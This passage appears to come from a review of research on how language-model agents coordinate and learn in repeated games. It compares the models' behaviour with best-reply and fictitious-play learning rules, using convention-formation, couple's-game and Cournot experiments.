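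### Conventions among agents that remember five meetings

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested models in a game with fully shared payoffs. A typical population had 24 copies of one model. At each step two of them met at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw the results of its last five meetings, including the partners' letters. The prompt included instructions to think step by step and to consider the history, but no rule for using it and no mention that the agents belonged to a population.

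All four models reached a convention in which every agent chose the same letter. Three did so within 15 population rounds, a measure of time adjusted for group size. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents needed about as many population rounds as populations of 24.

Agents that always played a best reply to their most recent meeting would never have agreed on a letter, because mismatched partners would only have swapped letters. The agents must therefore have also used older meetings, departed from best reply by chance, or preferred some letters to others.

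Ashery and colleagues also measured how one model, Llama 3.1, chose between two letters, Q and M, after each possible short history. After one failed meeting it switched to the partner's letter about 97% of the time. Both rules predict this, since one round is the whole history. After two meetings, the rules can differ if the two partners chose different letters:

| Agent's own letters | Partners' letters | Chance of choosing the latest partner's letter |
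|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 45% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 94% |
| M, M | M, Q | 84% |

A player using fictitious play is indifferent in all four cases, because each letter appears once. With random tie-breaking it would choose the latest letter half the time, whereas the model did so 77% of the time on average. The model therefore seems to give more weight to recent meetings. But every recall weight below 1 favours the latest letter, so these histories can't distinguish a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.9.

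They also can't show that the model forecasts anything. With only two letters, an agent that keeps its letter after a success and changes it after a failure makes the same choices as one that copies its last partner. With ten letters the two would differ, because after a failure the first agent could switch to any of the nine other letters, while the second would switch to its partner's.

The first two rows are the same history with Q and M exchanged, yet the model followed the latest partner in 45% of cases in one and 85% in the other. Neither learning rule would treat the letters differently. Before any meeting, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. After two meetings, it chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. Agents that choose M then meet more agents that choose M, which strengthens the preference.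 Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears in the population but not in a lone agent with no history.

### What it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then let a population agree on one of two letters and added committed agents who always chose the other. This is a good test of the learning rules because they make very different predictions.

Under pure best reply, one committed agent would eventually convert everybody. Whoever meets it adopts its letter, and meetings among the others leave the totals unchanged. Fictitious players who remember five meetings are harder to convert, because each needs to see the new letter at least three times out of five. In a large population with a committed share $c$, the share $x$ of all choices that go to the new letter settles where

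$$x=c+(1-c)\,(10x^3-15x^4+6x^5).$$

The second bracket is the chance of seeing the new letter in at least three of five meetings. When $c$ is below about 17%, the equation has a solution with a small $x$, and the new letter stays rare. Above that threshold, the only solution is $x=1$. With a memory of three meetings, the threshold is about 11%.

The models fitted neither prediction. The share of committed agents needed to make a population switch letters ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The 67% figure is hard to reconcile with best reply, since even half that share would convert best-repliers quickly, and it is far above the limit for fictitious players. The models' preferences between letters evidently mattered more than how they counted past meetings.

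### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

The main coordination game in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) is the couple's game, in which the players' interests are only partly aligned. Each player gets 10 for a match on their own favourite, 7 for a match on the other's, and nothing for a mismatch. Each game lasted ten rounds. The models received the payoffs and the full history, but no instructions on how to learn.

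People often take turns between A and B in the couple's game. GPT-4 did badly with a partner programmed to do this, starting with GPT-4's favourite, A. GPT-4 chose A in every round and so matched its partner half of the time, which Akata and colleagues call a behavioural flaw.

It is also exactly what a fictitious player would do. Such a player prefers A whenever the partner's frequency of A is above 7/17, or about 41%, and the frequency of A for a partner who starts on A and alternates never falls below 50%. A best-replier would do much worse, because it would always copy the action that the partner was about to leave. If every player starts on A, the results are:

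| Player | Matches in ten rounds | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the last round | 1 | 10 |
| Fictitious play | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 50 |
| A player who predicts every move | 10 | 85 |

Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 played well with partners who stuck to one option, but their example is a partner who always chose GPT-4's favourite. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used fictitious play, since a player who ignored the history and always chose its own favourite would score the same. Pairing GPT-4 with a partner who always chose the other option would distinguish the two strategies, because a fictitious player would switch to that option after one round.

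GPT-4 could predict the partner's alternating moves but did not use these predictions when choosing its own. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was correct from round 5 onwards. When it watched a game between two other players, it was correct from round 3. The researchers then told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and from round 5 it alternated along with the partner. In an experiment with 195 human participants, those paired with a GPT-4 that predicted first also matched more often and earned more in the couple's game.

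An agent that first predicts its partner's next move still plays a best reply, but it replies to a better forecast than best-reply dynamics or fictitious play provides, because neither rule accounts for a partner who takes turns.

Akata and colleagues also ran five models through 144 kinds of two-by-two game. GPT-4 earned 99% of its highest possible payoff in games where one outcome is best for both players, and 80% in the family that includes the couple's game. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of coordinating, because the highest possible payoff assumes that the partner always gives way. Even perfect turn-taking would earn only 85% of it in the couple's game. Also, when one outcome is obviously best for both players, a model can coordinate without learning anything from the history.

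In *FAIRGAME* (2025), four other models played copies of themselves in a repeated couple's game, and all coordinated more often as the rounds went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost every time, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed. Claude already coordinated more often than the others in the first round, before it had any history to learn from.

### A proof about agents that forecast whole strategies

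Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents approach equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually choose nearly best replies to those beliefs. These beliefs are about the partner's whole strategy, such as "always A" or "take turns", not just the next action. An agent who considers these two strategies can rule out "always A" the first time the partner plays B.

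Language models choose with some randomness, so Kang doesn't assume that they calculate an exact best reply. Instead, the agent draws one possible strategy at random, in proportion to how probable it seems, and best-replies to that. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives strategy $k$ probability $p_k$, the expected loss compared with an exact best reply is at most

$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

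If an agent assigns 90% probability to one partner strategy and 10% to another, the loss is at most 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of the partner's strategy.

Kang's key assumptions are that the partner's true strategy is among those the agent considers, and that the agent can eventually identify it from the history, or at least narrow the list to strategies that call for the same reply. These assumptions are hard to meet when the partner is also learning, because the list must then include the partner's way of learning. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that players generally cannot both predict each other and best-reply after every possible history. Kang avoids this problem by requiring good predictions only along the actual path of play.

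A second theorem covers agents that predict only the next action and best-reply to it, as GPT-4 does when told to predict first. Their play eventually reaches an equilibrium of the single-round game if their predictions become accurate. The result depends mostly on that condition, since mismatched players who best-reply simultaneously also act on predictions, but theirs are always wrong. Neither theorem guarantees that the equilibrium is good.

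Kang tested the theory with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games, with 20 runs of each game and at least 200 rounds per run. One version of the model chose directly, another had to predict first, and a third had to infer a strategy and evaluate replies to it. In the couple's game, all three versions matched in every round from 190 to 200. The direct version also reached an equilibrium in three of the other games, but never in a game between a seller and a buyer, where the other two versions always did.

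The direct version had no instruction to best-reply, but its prompt listed and described possible strategies, so it had more help than an ordinary player. The score covers only the end of each run, so pairs who matched in round 2 and pairs who needed 150 rounds would score the same. None of the five games has identical payoffs.

### Best reply on request, and a different way to cooperate

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, examined the written reasoning of agents based on Gemini Pro. In one game, agents bid for shares of a resource. In the other, a Cournot game, two firms choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, and firm $i$ earns

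$$x_i(15-x_1-x_2).$$

This is a potential game, and best replies lead to its equilibrium, where each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If both produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1.

When told to maximise their payoff in the current round only and to ignore the future, agents best-replied and settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds changed their actions very slowly. To obtain cooperation, Yao and colleagues used a prompt that largely spelled out how to cooperate. For the bidding game, they explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and told the agent to signal with a low bid, match a partner who bids low and punish one who doesn't.

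In a Cournot run that ended in cooperation, both agents began with a quantity of 5. In round 2 the first agent cut its quantity to 4, which lowered its own payoff from 25 to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The best reply to 4 is 5.5, but the second agent also cut its quantity to 4, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. The first agent's sacrifice resembles teaching in experiments with people. Near the end of a game the agents became more selfish, and in the last round one of them chose 5.25, the best reply to a partner producing 4.5.

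Yao and colleagues describe these choices by the weight an agent gives to the other's payoff, which rises from 0 to 1 during the run. At a weight of 1, both agents act as if they shared the total payoff, as in an identical-interest game. Simultaneous best reply would fail in that game because each agent would choose 7.5 minus the other's last quantity. Starting from 5 each, they would alternate between 5 and 2.5 each forever, earning a total of 50 every round, the same as at the selfish equilibrium, although 56.25 was available. The models avoided this by changing their quantities in small steps. However, the fitted weight is more a description than a test, because some weight would fit almost any quantity.

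### The rules as procedures for organising models

Two other projects use a learning rule to make models work together, rather than studying what models do by themselves. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, assign one agent to each party in a game or negotiation, and each agent writes a strategy in plain language. In every round, the model summarises each party's past strategies, and each agent then writes a best reply to the summaries of the others. After the last round, the method returns a summary of each agent's own strategies. In 13 competitive games and negotiations, these strategies did better than those from the comparison methods, both on average and against opponents who adapted to exploit them.

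The summaries replace empirical frequencies, so the convergence proofs for fictitious play don't directly apply. Returning an average of past strategies also makes more sense in competitive games than in coordination games. If two agents kept swapping between the station and the library, each agent's average strategy would be to go to each place half of the time, so they would meet only half of the time.

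Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use iterated best reply instead. Each player is a computer program, and a language model rewrites one player's program in reply to the other's code, which stays fixed during that step. The model improves the program using the program's payoff and tests of whether it runs. Lin and colleagues report that this method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative task in which agents forage on a grid. The model can read the partner's code, so it doesn't have to guess the partner's strategy from past actions, which is the hard part for both learning rules.

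### Matching without learning

Copies of one model can match because they have the same preferences. If each copy independently chooses option $k$ with probability $p_k$, two copies match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. With ten equally likely letters this is 10%, but if one letter gets 90% of the choices, it is at least 81% before any learning. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on the letter A, because nearly every agent chose it from the start. They had shuffled the list for each agent so that agents couldn't match by choosing whatever came first, but shuffling didn't remove the agents' preference for A.

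In the couple's game, the same similarity can hinder coordination. If every copy chooses its own favourite, their actions don't match, which may be why three of the four models in *FAIRGAME* tended to choose opposite actions in the first round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two versions of the couple's game that differ only in which label favours which player, so that researchers can detect a preference for a label. It also includes a game in which players must converge on whichever option stands out. That game measures shared preferences directly, so success in it is weak evidence of learning from history. An experimenter could test learning more cleanly by giving each player different private names for the actions. A shared preference for a name would then not help the players match, and they could coordinate reliably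 only by using the history.

Models may also recognise a game from their training data. The couple's game and its usual solutions appear in many textbooks, so a model that takes turns may be recalling an answer rather than working it out from its partner's behaviour. Akata and colleagues replaced the action names with the letters F and J and tried other cover stories, and GPT-4 behaved the same way each time. This rules out an effect of the wording, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Games with newly drawn payoffs would be harder to recall.

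These results also go out of date quickly. The models that Ashery and colleagues tested with shared payoffs date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-4 needed an extra instruction to coordinate with a partner who took turns, while a small open model from 2026 matched reliably in the couple's game without being told to predict. The two experiments used different partners, prompts and numbers of rounds, so we can't tell from them how much of the change is due to better models.
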